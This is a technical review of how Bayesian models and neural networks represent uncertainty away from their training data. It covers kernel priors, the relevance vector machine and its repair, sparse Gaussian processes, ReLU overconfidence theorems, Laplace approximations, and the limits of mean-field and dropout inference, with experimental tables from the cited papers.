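With the pairs of handwritten digits, D'Angelo and Henning looked for individual failures of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. They compared the lowest-variance image from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with the highest-variance digit from the test set. The clothing image had much lower variance than the digit. Over whole datasets, however, the same network did well.

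| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, clothing | AUROC, other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.893 | 0.849 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| ReLU | 98.86% | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 1 | 98.88% | 0.993 | 0.880 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 100 | 98.99% | 0.973 | 0.895 |

The ReLU kernel, which looked unsuitable in the plane, separates clothing from digits slightly better than the RBF kernels do. A plausible reason is that the clothing images are brighter. Clothing fills more of the frame than a thin pen stroke, so these images have larger norms, and the ReLU prior variance grows with the squared norm. If so, the ReLU kernel would do worse on unfamiliar images that are as dark as the digits. The results for the other digits are consistent with this, since those images are about as bright as the familiar ones and the ReLU kernel has no advantage on them.

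A good AUROC on one OOD dataset is also weak evidence of a good AUROC on another, because the space of unfamiliar inputs is far too large to cover with test sets. D'Angelo and Henning therefore propose drawing inputs from regions where the variance is low and checking whether they look like the data, instead of choosing unfamiliar inputs and checking that the variance is high. They draw inputs with probability proportional to exp(−s(x)/T), where s(x) is the standard deviation of the function value at x and T is a constant.

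In one case, a Gaussian process with the cosine-network kernel learned the left half of a curve, then generated inputs from the regions where its uncertainty was low and labelled them with its own predictions. After being fitted to these points and the real data from the right half, the model was close to one trained on all the real data.

The check reveals problems on image data. For the ReLU network, each search covered a plane through a test image and its two nearest training images, and the point of lowest uncertainty on the plane barely resembled a digit. With the RBF kernel, the low-variance region is a set of balls around the training images, which can include some images of clothing while missing real digits.

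The result of the check depends on how strongly it favours low variance. Suppose the standard deviation is 0 in the tenth of the input space that holds the data and 1 everywhere else. With T = 1, as in the curve experiment, only 23% of the samples come from the data region, even though the variance identifies that region perfectly. For a prior variance of 1, the paper suggests making the sampling probability proportional to one minus the variance instead, and all the samples in this example would then come from the data region.

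The check also catches only one kind of error, low variance on unfamiliar inputs. A model with an RBF kernel and a tiny length scale would pass because its low-variance samples would be near copies of training images, even though it would flag almost every new digit as unfamiliar.

### Does better generalisation mean worse detection?

D'Angelo and Henning suspect that the two goals conflict. Their main example is the periodic kernel, which predicted the sine wave better than the RBF kernel but was worse at signalling unfamiliar inputs. They support it with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected error on new data from the training distribution. With N observations and a constant β, the bound is lowest when

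N·β·(average training loss) + KL(posterior, prior)

is lowest. The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the prior contains only periodic functions, the data have fewer functions to rule out, so the posterior can stay closer to it. High variance away from the data needs the reverse, a prior that includes many different functions. The marginal likelihood also favoured the periodic kernel.

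This shows that a conflict can occur, and D'Angelo and Henning claim only that. Their digit experiments don't show a general conflict. Raising the RBF length scale from 1 to 5 improved the accuracy and both AUROCs. Replacing that kernel with the ReLU kernel lowered the accuracy, raised the AUROC on clothing and slightly lowered it on the other digits. The differences in accuracy between kernels are smaller than the variation between pairs of digits, so these results are weak evidence either way.

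Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Bayesian inference under the matching infinite-width prior. The Bayesian version was more accurate (60.9% against 57.6%), and its average confidence on images of house numbers from SVHN was 0.463, compared with 0.718 for the trained networks. They conclude that ordinary training, rather than the prior, is partly responsible for the networks' poor calibration. But the Bayesian version was also less confident on CIFAR-10 itself, so its lower confidence on SVHN does not show that it separates the two datasets better. They also found that performance was sensitive to the kernel's parameters, which they chose from 250 trials.

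### Directions that the training data never vary in

The conflict is sharper when a model must stay accurate on slightly shifted inputs. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that networks sampled with HMC detect OOD inputs well but generalise surprisingly poorly under domain shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) attributes this poor generalisation to weights about which the data contain no information.

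Images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have a black border, so some pixels are zero in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels multiply zero throughout training, so they don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats them as independent of the other weights, their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise brightens the border at test time, it passes into the rest of the network through weights drawn from the prior.

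Ordinary training doesn't have this problem as long as it penalises large weights. It looks for the single most probable set of weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Nonzero border weights don't improve the fit to the training data, so the penalty drives them to zero and the predictions don't depend on the border.

Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same happens for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, such as a weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the dataset. They confirmed this by projecting sampled first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images. Along the components with almost no variance, the weights' distribution almost exactly matched the prior.

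In a linear model, these random weights would raise the variance of the prediction but not change its average. In a ReLU network they change the average too. With a prior variance of 0.01 per weight, one of the settings Izmailov and colleagues used, brightening 100 border pixels by one unit adds a variance of 1 to the input of each hidden unit. A unit whose input was 0 now outputs 0.40 on average instead of 0, and one whose input was −1 outputs 0.08 on average instead of 0, which distorts the inputs to every later layer.

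The loss of accuracy can be large. A ResNet-20, a standard image network, was over 5% more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with HMC than with MAP training. On heavily pixelated versions, which people can still recognise, it scored 44% with HMC and 69% with MAP. On MNIST images with fog or changed brightness, a small convolutional BNN with one of the priors did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Very small training sets leave more directions unconstrained, and a BNN trained on them does worse than MAP even without any shift. With 50 training digits, the BNN scored 53.4% and MAP 66.4%, and with 1,000 the two were level.

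The same network can have low variance in a gap between two clusters of training data and high variance on a slightly noisy digit. The gap lies along a direction in which the training inputs vary, so the data constrain the weights for that direction. The border pixels never vary in the training images, so their weights keep the full prior spread. This spread helps detection because it raises the variance whenever an input contains something that no training image had, but it does so whether or not the change matters for the answer. Izmailov and colleagues object that a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" when an image is slightly unusual but still clearly recognisable.

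The EmpCov prior gives first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and ε is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is ε. This prior made BNNs competitive with deep ensembles under many shifts, though they still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast. It did not meaningfully help when the training images contained a misleading cue, ten pixels that perfectly matched the label and were absent at test time.

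EmpCov also removes much of the variance that a detector could use to identify unfamiliar inputs. If the weights for the border are almost zero, an image whose only unusual feature is a bright border gets almost the same variance as one with a black border. Deep ensembles can have the same problem, since each member is roughly a MAP solution and the penalty on large weights shrinks the border weights toward zero. Without that penalty, the border weights would stay at their random starting values, and the members could disagree about such an image.

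The training data contain no examples with a bright border, so they cannot determine which behaviour is right. D'Angelo and Henning argue more generally that the prior has to specify how a model generalises under distribution shift.

### Priors placed directly on functions

When a weight prior implies unsuitable functions, one remedy is to choose a prior over functions first, such as a GP with suitable behaviour, and then adjust the network to approximate it. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, do this by making the activation function trainable, and report that a single wide hidden layer is then enough to match the priors they want. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) instead constructs the weight prior from a kernel, for functions on a stated input domain.

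These methods all require a stated domain. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with the ridgelet prior, a weight prior designed to reproduce a given GP. They compared functions from a network with 3,000 tanh units under this prior with the GP's functions, and marked the interval on which the method had matched them. There is no reason to expect the match to hold outside such an interval. Each tanh unit flattens out far from the origin, so a finite sum of them does too, while functions drawn from a GP with an RBF kernel keep fluctuating.

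The region is easy to choose for a two-dimensional plot but hard to choose for images, because methods usually enforce the match at a finite set of inputs. A grid with ten values per coordinate has 100 points in the plane, but 10⁷⁸⁴ points for images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. In practice, someone has to decide which unfamiliar inputs the model should be unsure about, which D'Angelo and Henning compare to training on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples.

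Function priors also make variational inference difficult. Standard variational methods search for an approximate posterior that fits the data and has a small KL divergence from the prior, but the divergence between distributions over functions is often infinite. For example, it is infinite between two GPs with the same RBF kernel except that one has twice the variance of the other, because a function's values at infinitely many inputs would be enough to tell with certainty which GP it came from.

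*Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which stays finite. It compares two functions by averaging their squared difference over the input distribution, so functions that differ only in a gap where inputs never occur count as the same. The approximation's kernel may still produce high variance in the gap, but this does not improve the training objective.

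*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts a prior on the distribution that produced the data, so that uncertainty about the network's weights follows from uncertainty about that distribution. Each draw from the posterior reweights the observed examples and adds imaginary ones from a base distribution F₀, and the network then trains on the result. The paper claims that this preserves uncertainty wherever there are no observations. In a gap in the data, the only examples would be imaginary ones that change from draw to draw, so the trained networks' predictions should differ there. But this depends on F₀ covering the gap. If it places no examples there, there is much less to make the predictions differ.

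## Uncertainty far outside the data in models with finitely many features

Most of the kernels so far correspond to models with infinitely many features. A feature is a function of the input, such as a bump around one location or the output of one hidden unit. A model that predicts with a weighted sum of M fixed features has only M weights to learn, which keeps computation manageable on large datasets. But its function variance comes entirely from uncertainty about those weights. M noise-free observations are usually enough to determine all of them, and the function variance is then zero everywhere, even far from any observation. With noise or fewer observations, some variance remains, and where it remains depends on the shape of the features.

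### Local features and the relevance vector machine

The relevance vector machine (RVM), a regression method that Tipping introduced in 2001, usually starts with one feature per training input, a Gaussian bump exp(−distance²/2λ²) centred on that input, where λ is the bump's width. Each feature's weight has its own prior variance τⱼ, and training chooses these variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. Many of the variances shrink to zero, which removes their features from the model, and the training inputs whose features remain are called relevance vectors.

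The predictive variance at an input x is

v(x) = σ² + φ(x)Σφ(x)ᵀ

Here σ² is the noise variance, φ(x) is the row of feature values at x, and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. Since Σ is the same for every x, the predictive variance depends on x only through φ(x). Far from all the centres, every bump is close to zero, so the function variance is also close to zero and the predictive variance is close to σ².

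With one feature of width λ centred at zero and a prior weight variance of 1, the prior function variance is exp(−x²/λ²). Three widths from the centre, this is e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. One observation at the centre, with a noise variance of 0.1, reduces the function variance to 0.09 at the observation, 0.03 one width away and 0.00001 three widths away. A detector that used this variance would rank the observed input as the least familiar of the three. The prior variance is also small in the middle of a wide gap between features. If the nearest features on either side are three widths from the midpoint and have unit weight variances, the prior variance there is about 0.0002.

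Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, trace the fault to the prior. A sum of features with independent Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process with the kernel

k(x, x′) = Σⱼ τⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′)

This kernel is degenerate, meaning it has finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, and its prior contains at most M linearly independent functions. If function values are drawn from the prior one input at a time, the first M can vary, but the rest are then essentially fixed.

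The RVM lacks variance far from the data only because it has no bumps there. If we instead space the bumps evenly along the whole line, and let their number go to infinity while shrinking their weight variances to match, the kernel becomes an RBF kernel with length scale √2·λ, whose prior variance is the same everywhere.

### Adding a feature at the test input

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela therefore add the missing bump at prediction time. Their modified model, RVM\*, trains in the usual way, but for each test input it adds one feature centred on that input, with prior weight variance τ\*. The predictive variance rises by

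e² / (1/τ\* + s)

The term e measures how poorly the existing features reproduce the new one at the test input, and s is larger when the data contain more information about the new weight. In the one-feature example with τ\* = 1, adding the new feature raises the function variance at the observation only from 0.091 to 0.095. Three widths away, e is almost 1 and s is almost 0, so the variance rises from 0.00001 to about 1.

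The modeller has to choose τ\*, because it can't usefully be set by maximising the marginal likelihood. A feature far from the data doesn't help to fit them, so the maximisation would typically remove that feature and restore the original fault. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela set τ\* to the variance of the observed outputs, which amounts to assuming that the function can vary as much elsewhere as it does in the data.

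The repair also gives up most of the RVM's speed. The original RVM needs about M² operations to compute a variance and can discard the training set, whereas RVM\* must keep all N training examples and needs about M·N operations. RVM\* was proposed as a way to test the diagnosis rather than as a practical method.

They tested it on Boston house prices, with 13 input variables and about 455 training examples in each of ten splits. The RVM kept 27 features on average. The last column below is the average negative log density each model assigned to the true price. Lower is better in both columns.

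| Model | Squared error | Negative log density |
|---|---|---|
| RVM | 0.138 | 0.469 |
| RVM\* | 0.135 | 0.408 |
| Full GP, RBF kernel | 0.092 | 0.219 |

The squared errors of the RVM and RVM\* do not differ significantly, so the better density must come mostly from better variances. The full GP also predicts the prices themselves more accurately, which suggests that the RVM had deleted too many features. The three models ranked in the same order on data from a simulated robot arm. In both experiments the test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the results are weak evidence of how well RVM\* would recognise an unfamiliar input.

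The RVM's uncertainty can fail to grow away from the data even when its features grow without limit. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela found this with log(1 + distance²). A likely reason is that these features become almost equal far away. The function there depends on little more than the sum of the weights, which the data can determine well even when the individual weights remain uncertain. Adding a feature centred at the test input helped here too, even though the feature is zero there, because it changes the posterior of the other weights.

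### Sparse Gaussian processes and Fourier features

Sparse GP approximations also reduce the problem to a small set of numbers, but most of them avoid the RVM's fault. They pass information from the training data to the prediction through the function's values at m chosen locations, called inducing inputs. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) compares these methods by working out the prior each one effectively uses.

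The subset-of-regressors method treats the function everywhere else as an exact combination of those m values. This gives it a degenerate kernel and the same fault as the RVM. With one inducing input and an RBF kernel of variance 1, its prior variance three length scales from that input is again e⁻⁹.

The deterministic training conditional makes that assumption for the training inputs but not for the test input. It predicts the same mean, but its variance includes the part of the test value's prior variance that the inducing values cannot explain. In the example, this part adds 0.9999 to the variance. Two more accurate methods, the fully and the partially independent training conditional, also keep this term. All of these methods can run with similar amounts of computation, so limiting computation does not by itself make the variance vanish far from the data. The Nyström approximation has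 a different defect, which is that its formula can give a negative variance.

Random Fourier features approximate a kernel with cosine waves of random frequency. The waves extend over the whole input space, so the prior variance is about right everywhere, but fitting the data can use up the model's degrees of freedom, a problem called variance starvation. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with 500 features, where fitting the data leaves arbitrary predictions and too little uncertainty elsewhere. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020), a model with 2,000 features already shows signs of it at 1,000 observations, and the problem worsens with more data. The paper attributes this to cosine waves efficiently representing only functions that behave alike everywhere. This suits the prior but usually not the posterior,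 which is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere.

Choosing the frequencies more carefully does not always prevent a model from underestimating its uncertainty. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) compares several versions on 5,000 observations. The version with random frequencies severely underestimated the uncertainty, and one with frequencies from a numerical integration rule underestimated it where the data were sparse.

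### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far away

A ReLU unit grows without limit on one side of its bend, so the function variance of a Bayesian ReLU network usually grows far from the data, as it did for the straight line. An ordinary ReLU classifier has only one set of weights, so it has no function variance. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a classifier's confidence, the probability of its most probable class, tends to 100% along almost every ray from the origin.

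The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each one. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves the point αx outward along a ray. Once the point leaves a region, it can't return, because a convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains everything between them. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually stay in one of them.

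In that last region the scores of the classes are linear in α. Unless two classes have the same slope, the difference between the best score and any other grows without limit. With two classes, the network converts a single score, the logit z, into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z = α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. This argument does not depend on the distance from the training data or on whether the answer is right.

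Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the rise in confidence farther from the data. Training networks to be unsure about noise can move it much farther. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by α and looked for the smallest value that gave 99.9% confidence. For ordinary networks, the median was 1.5 after training on MNIST digits and 8.1 after training on CIFAR-10. Training on noise raised these medians to 3 × 10¹⁵ and 45.3, but an α large enough to give 99.9% confidence always existed.

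The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, but pixel values are bounded. Still, when Hein and colleagues clipped the rescaled noise to valid pixel values, the ordinary networks had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images for each of four training sets.

They also prove that a classifier built from Gaussian bumps does the opposite, giving each of K classes a probability close to 1/K far from the data, because every score tends to the same value. A Bayesian classifier with RVM features would drift to 50/50 for the same reason, and Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela note that this partly hides the missing variance in classification. The drift hides it only in the total entropy. The mutual information is still close to zero, because every function in the posterior is nearly zero there and so all the models predict about 50/50.

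### A Gaussian distribution over the weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. The logit at an input then has a mean m and a variance v, and the averaged probability is approximately the logistic function of

m / √(1 + πv/8)

In the last region of a ray, the mean grows in proportion to α and the variance to α². If both coefficients are 1, the expression becomes α/√(1 + πα²/8), which tends to √(8/π), or about 1.60, as α grows. The confidence therefore tends to about 83%, compared with 100% for the ordinary network and 50% for a completely unsure one.

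Without the approximation, the limit is 84%. Far along the ray, nearly every sampled network gives one class a probability near 1, and for 84% of the networks it is the same class. The total entropy is then 0.63 bits, all of it mutual information, so the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

The limit depends on how fast the logit's standard deviation grows compared with its mean. If it grows only a tenth as fast, the confidence tends to more than 99.99%. For a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, with mean μ and covariance Σ, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the approximate confidence tends to at most the logistic function of

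‖μ‖ / √(π·λ_min/8)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This is below 100% whenever λ_min is positive, but a direction in which the data have determined the weights well can make it a very weak bound. They prove a similar result for a Gaussian over all the layers.

They obtain the Gaussian with the Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there, so a sharp peak gives a small variance. The last-layer version does this only for the final weights and treats the rest of the network as fixed features. It works on an already trained network. For two classes, the formula above leaves every predicted label unchanged, because dividing the logit by a positive number can't change its sign. Gillis and Trappenberg list two limitations: the method assumes a posterior with a single Gaussian peak, and it ignores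 any uncertainty about the features.

The prior variance of the weights determines how far confidence falls. A very small variance recovers the ordinary network, while a very large one lowers confidence on familiar inputs too. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a value that kept confidence high on validation images and low on random noise. In their test for two-class problems, which used noise multiplied by 100, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6% for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes and from 100% to 67.5% for a pair of digits. The AUROC was above 0.99 in both cases.

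The test noise was a scaled-up version of the noise used for tuning, which makes this result less impressive. The method also lowered the average confidence on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 79.4%.

The proofs cover only two classes, and the experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced the confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. The confidence of the ten-class digit network stayed at 99.9%, with an AUROC of 0.096, so the detector usually ranked noise as more familiar than digits. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973. When the unfamiliar inputs for the CIFAR-10 network were real photographs of house numbers from SVHN, the last-layer method raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964.

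### The infinite-feature extension

The variance has to grow faster than α² for the confidence to reach 50%. In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig achieve this by adding a Gaussian process with infinitely many ReLU features.

In one dimension these features bend at evenly spaced points c, from the origin outward without end. At a positive input x, only the features with c below x are active, and each has the value x − c. As the spacing shrinks, the prior variance becomes

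σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

where σ² now sets the overall scale of the added variance. A finite network eventually passes its last bend, after which it has a fixed number of active features whose squares grow as x². Here new features keep becoming active, which supplies the extra factor of x. A mirror image of the construction covers negative inputs, and for inputs with several coordinates the method averages the variances over the coordinates.

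An infinite number of features is not enough by itself. The bends must also continue at a steady density however far out one goes. In the infinitely wide ReLU network of the previous section, most of the bends lay near the origin, so the prior variance, 1.5 + x²/2, grew only quadratically.

The table continues the example with unit coefficients. The added process has mean zero and σ² = 1, so the logit has mean α and variance α² + α³/3.

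| α | Single set of weights | Gaussian weights | Gaussian weights with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 74% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 83% | 68% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 83% | 57% |
| Limit | 100% | 83% | 50% |

Far from the data, the input to the logistic function shrinks only as 1/√α, so the confidence in this example approaches 50% slowly. Kristiadi and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of classes C, every probability tends to 1/C. On rescaled test images, the probabilities from their extended networks approached 1/C at fairly small α.

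The added variance is zero at the origin and small near it, so if the data are centred there and suitably scaled, one can add it to the variance of a trained Bayesian network without repeating the inference. But the extension then adds little variance for unfamiliar inputs at ordinary distances from the origin. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the kernel to the outputs of the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the centre.

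They tested this version on five unfamiliar datasets for each training set. It reduced the average FPR@95 of the last-layer Laplace method from 24.8% to 3.9% on digits, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10. Tuning the extension on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2%, but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images.

Linear growth along a ray can also help a detector that measures density. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem about networks that fit a probability density to their own features. If the rows of the linear map in the last region are independent, the features go to infinity along almost every ray, so the density falls to zero. The model treats a low density as a lack of evidence for its prediction.

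### What the limits leave open in a gap

These theorems describe what happens as α goes to infinity. They guarantee nothing in a gap between two groups of training data, because the gap lies at a finite distance.

For the last-layer method, the variance in a gap can be low for the same reason as in the straight-line model. If no hidden unit switches on or off along a line across the gap, the features change linearly along it, and the function variance φ(x)Σφ(x)ᵀ is a quadratic that curves upward or stays flat. The variance inside the gap therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the two edges, whatever the covariance Σ of the last-layer weights. It can be higher in the middle only if some hidden units switch on or off inside the gap, and fitting the training data does little to put them there.

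The infinite-feature extension does not correct the variance in such a gap either. With groups of data at −1 and 1 and σ² = 1, it adds a variance of 0.33 at each group and none at the midpoint, because its variance depends on distance from the origin, not from the data. Applying the kernel to the hidden layers helps only if the network happens to map the midpoint far from the centre of its training representations.

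## How approximate inference loses uncertainty between groups of data

Even if a Bayesian neural network's exact posterior gives high predictive variance between groups of data, an approximation to it may not. Most methods choose a family of simple distributions over the weights and search it for the distribution closest to the exact posterior. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore examines whether a method's family contains a distribution with the right variance, and whether training finds it.

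### Mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout

Variational inference balances fit to the data against KL divergence from the prior by choosing the distribution q that maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)] − KL(q, prior)

In the mean-field version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian. A network with 1,000 weights then needs 2,000 numbers to describe q, compared with 501,500 for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

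Dropout is a training technique that switches off each hidden unit with probability p at every step. Practitioners normally stop using dropout after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the network many times on the same input and takes the spread of the outputs as function variance. One can read this as a form of variational inference, although the training objective is not strictly an ELBO. Each weight has a single value, so all the randomness comes from which units are switched off. Most versions never switch off the inputs, so the first layer's weights have no randomness.

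### Why independent weights prevent a rise in the gap

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the paper proves a limit on each family. When dropout is not applied to the inputs, the function variance is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two points p and q it never exceeds the larger of its values at p and q.

With a mean-field Gaussian, the limit is

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

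This holds for a point r between p and q if the line joining p and q passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are. It also holds if the line is parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q are.

Suppose a one-dimensional dataset has groups at −1 and 1, and the function variance is 0.01 at each. The variance anywhere between them can then be at most 0.01 with dropout and 0.02 with mean-field inference, so the mean-field error bars can be at most 41% wider in the gap than at the data. These limits depend only on the approximating family, so changing the prior or optimiser cannot raise them. The mean-field limit also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussians, such as a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

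The proof starts by fixing the first-layer weights. Hidden unit i then outputs h(aᵢ(x)), where h is the ReLU and aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the output weights vᵢ are independent, their variances simply add:

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[vᵢ] h(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

A squared ReLU is zero on one side of its bend and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex, and so is any sum of squared ReLUs with non-negative coefficients. This completes the proof for dropout. If the output weights were dependent, the sum would also contain covariance terms, and negative covariances could make the variance rise in the gap.

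A model with three fixed hidden units, h(x + 1), h(x) and h(x − 1), shows how much the covariances matter. Its three output weights have independent standard normal priors, it has no bias, and the function is observed at −1, 1 and 2 with a noise variance of 0.01. The combination h(x + 1) − 2h(x) + h(x − 1) is a triangular bump with height 1 at x = 0 and zero at all three observations, so the data cannot determine how much of it the function contains. Representing this uncertainty requires posterior covariances that allow the second weight to fall by two when the first and third each rise by one.

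| Input | Exact function variance | Best mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

The last column comes from maximising the ELBO exactly, which is possible for a model this simple. The mean-field approximation draws the three weights independently, so a change in the first weight large enough to matter at the midpoint would ruin the fit at 1 and 2. The approximation therefore gives that weight very little variance, which makes the predictive variance at the midpoint about 200 times too small.

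In mean-field inference the first-layer weights are random too, which adds a second contribution to the variance. Each hidden unit's share of this contribution is not convex, but it increases with distance from the origin on one side, where it is at least as large as at the mirror-image point on the other side. A unit's share at r is therefore no larger than its share at one of the two ends. Which end this is can differ between units, so the upper bound on the variance at r is the sum of the variances at both ends.

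Foong and colleagues explain the effect of random first-layer weights by where the function bends. In a simplified version of their example, a single ReLU unit must output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. It can bend at 0.2 and rise with slope 1.25, or bend at 0.5 and rise with slope 2. The two functions agree at the observations but differ at x = 0.5, where they give 0.375 and 0. If the approximation draws the bend and the slope independently, it will sometimes combine a bend at 0.5 with a slope of 1.25 and output 0.625 at x = 1 instead of the observed 1. It can avoid such errors only by fixing the bend, which removes the uncertainty in the gap. Foong and colleagues add that in practice mean-field training prunes hidden units so that it has to fix as few weights as possible.

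### Comparisons with exact inference

Exact inference in a straight-line model also gives a convex variance, so these limits alone do not show that approximation does any harm. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore compares both approximations with two stand-ins for the exact posterior of a network with 50 hidden ReLU units: an HMC run with 250,000 samples and exact inference in the infinitely wide network. The data were two clusters in the plane, around (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

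The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both gave a much higher variance near the origin than at the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no higher variance between the clusters than at them, so the approximations, rather than the model, must have removed the rise. The size of the rise under exact inference still depends on the prior. This comparison used a wide weight prior, with σ_w = 4, and a gap centred on the origin, where ReLU functions bend most.

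The paper also tested the families without the ELBO by fitting 50-unit networks directly to a target variance that rose in the gap. Both families gave too little variance near the origin and too much farther out. In another experiment with five-dimensional inputs, the lines between clusters had random directions, so the mean-field theorem did not cover them. Both approximations were again often more confident between the clusters than at them.

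Foong and colleagues traced the fault to the output weights by comparing three ReLU networks trained on the two-cluster sine wave from the start of this report. The first used mean-field inference for all its weights, and the second used it only for the output weights, with the first layer fixed. Both had convex variance. The third also had a fixed first layer but used exact Bayesian linear regression for the output weights, which keeps their covariances, and its variance rose in the gap between the clusters.

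### Laplace approximations with a full covariance matrix

Foong and colleagues also tested the Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix Σ over all the weights. It can make predictions in two ways. The sampled version draws weights from the Gaussian and runs the network with them. The linearised version replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights ŵ:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + g(x)ᵀ(w − ŵ)

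Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and the function variance is g(x)ᵀΣg(x).

On the sine wave, with 50 tanh units, the linearised version gave narrow error bars at both clusters and wider ones in the gap, much like HMC. The sampled version fitted so badly that its error bars would have filled the plot. Linearising is a further approximation, but it helps because, with the version of Σ that Foong and colleagues used, the Gaussian is the exact posterior of the tangent model. Changes in one weight therefore compensate for changes in another and the tangent model still fits the data, whereas in the real network the same changes move the function away from the data.

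Linearisation works less well with ReLU units because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on, which makes the variance jump too. Computing Σ also requires inverting a matrix with one row per weight, so ten times as many weights require about a thousand times as much computation.

Foong and colleagues made "gap splits" of nine standard datasets from the UCI repository, because the usual random test splits would hide these differences. They made one split for each input variable by sorting the examples by that variable, then testing on the middle third and training on the outer two.

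On seven of the datasets, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace performed about equally well. The table shows the average log-likelihood per test example on the other two, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Higher values are better.

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single set of weights (MAP) | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
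| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |

Mean-field inference's score of −385 on the naval data corresponds to errors of about 28 predicted standard deviations. On random splits of the same data, mean-field inference did better than a single set of weights, but in the gap it did no better than a model with no function variance.

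Foong and colleagues prefer linearised Laplace because it did well on the random splits and avoided the worst failures in the gaps, but its errors in the naval gap were still about six predicted standard deviations. Full-covariance variational inference and sampled Laplace did better there, but their low scores on the random splits suggest that their predictive variance was high everywhere. A detector works only if the variance differs between familiar inputs and the gap, which log-likelihood does not measure.

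The results on the other seven datasets also need some care, because a model with almost no function variance in a gap can still score well there if the function continues much as it did outside. In the energy and naval data, by contrast, the function behaves very differently in the middle third. The scores on the energy gap also vary greatly between splits, with a standard error of 59 for mean-field inference.

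### Choosing which examples to label

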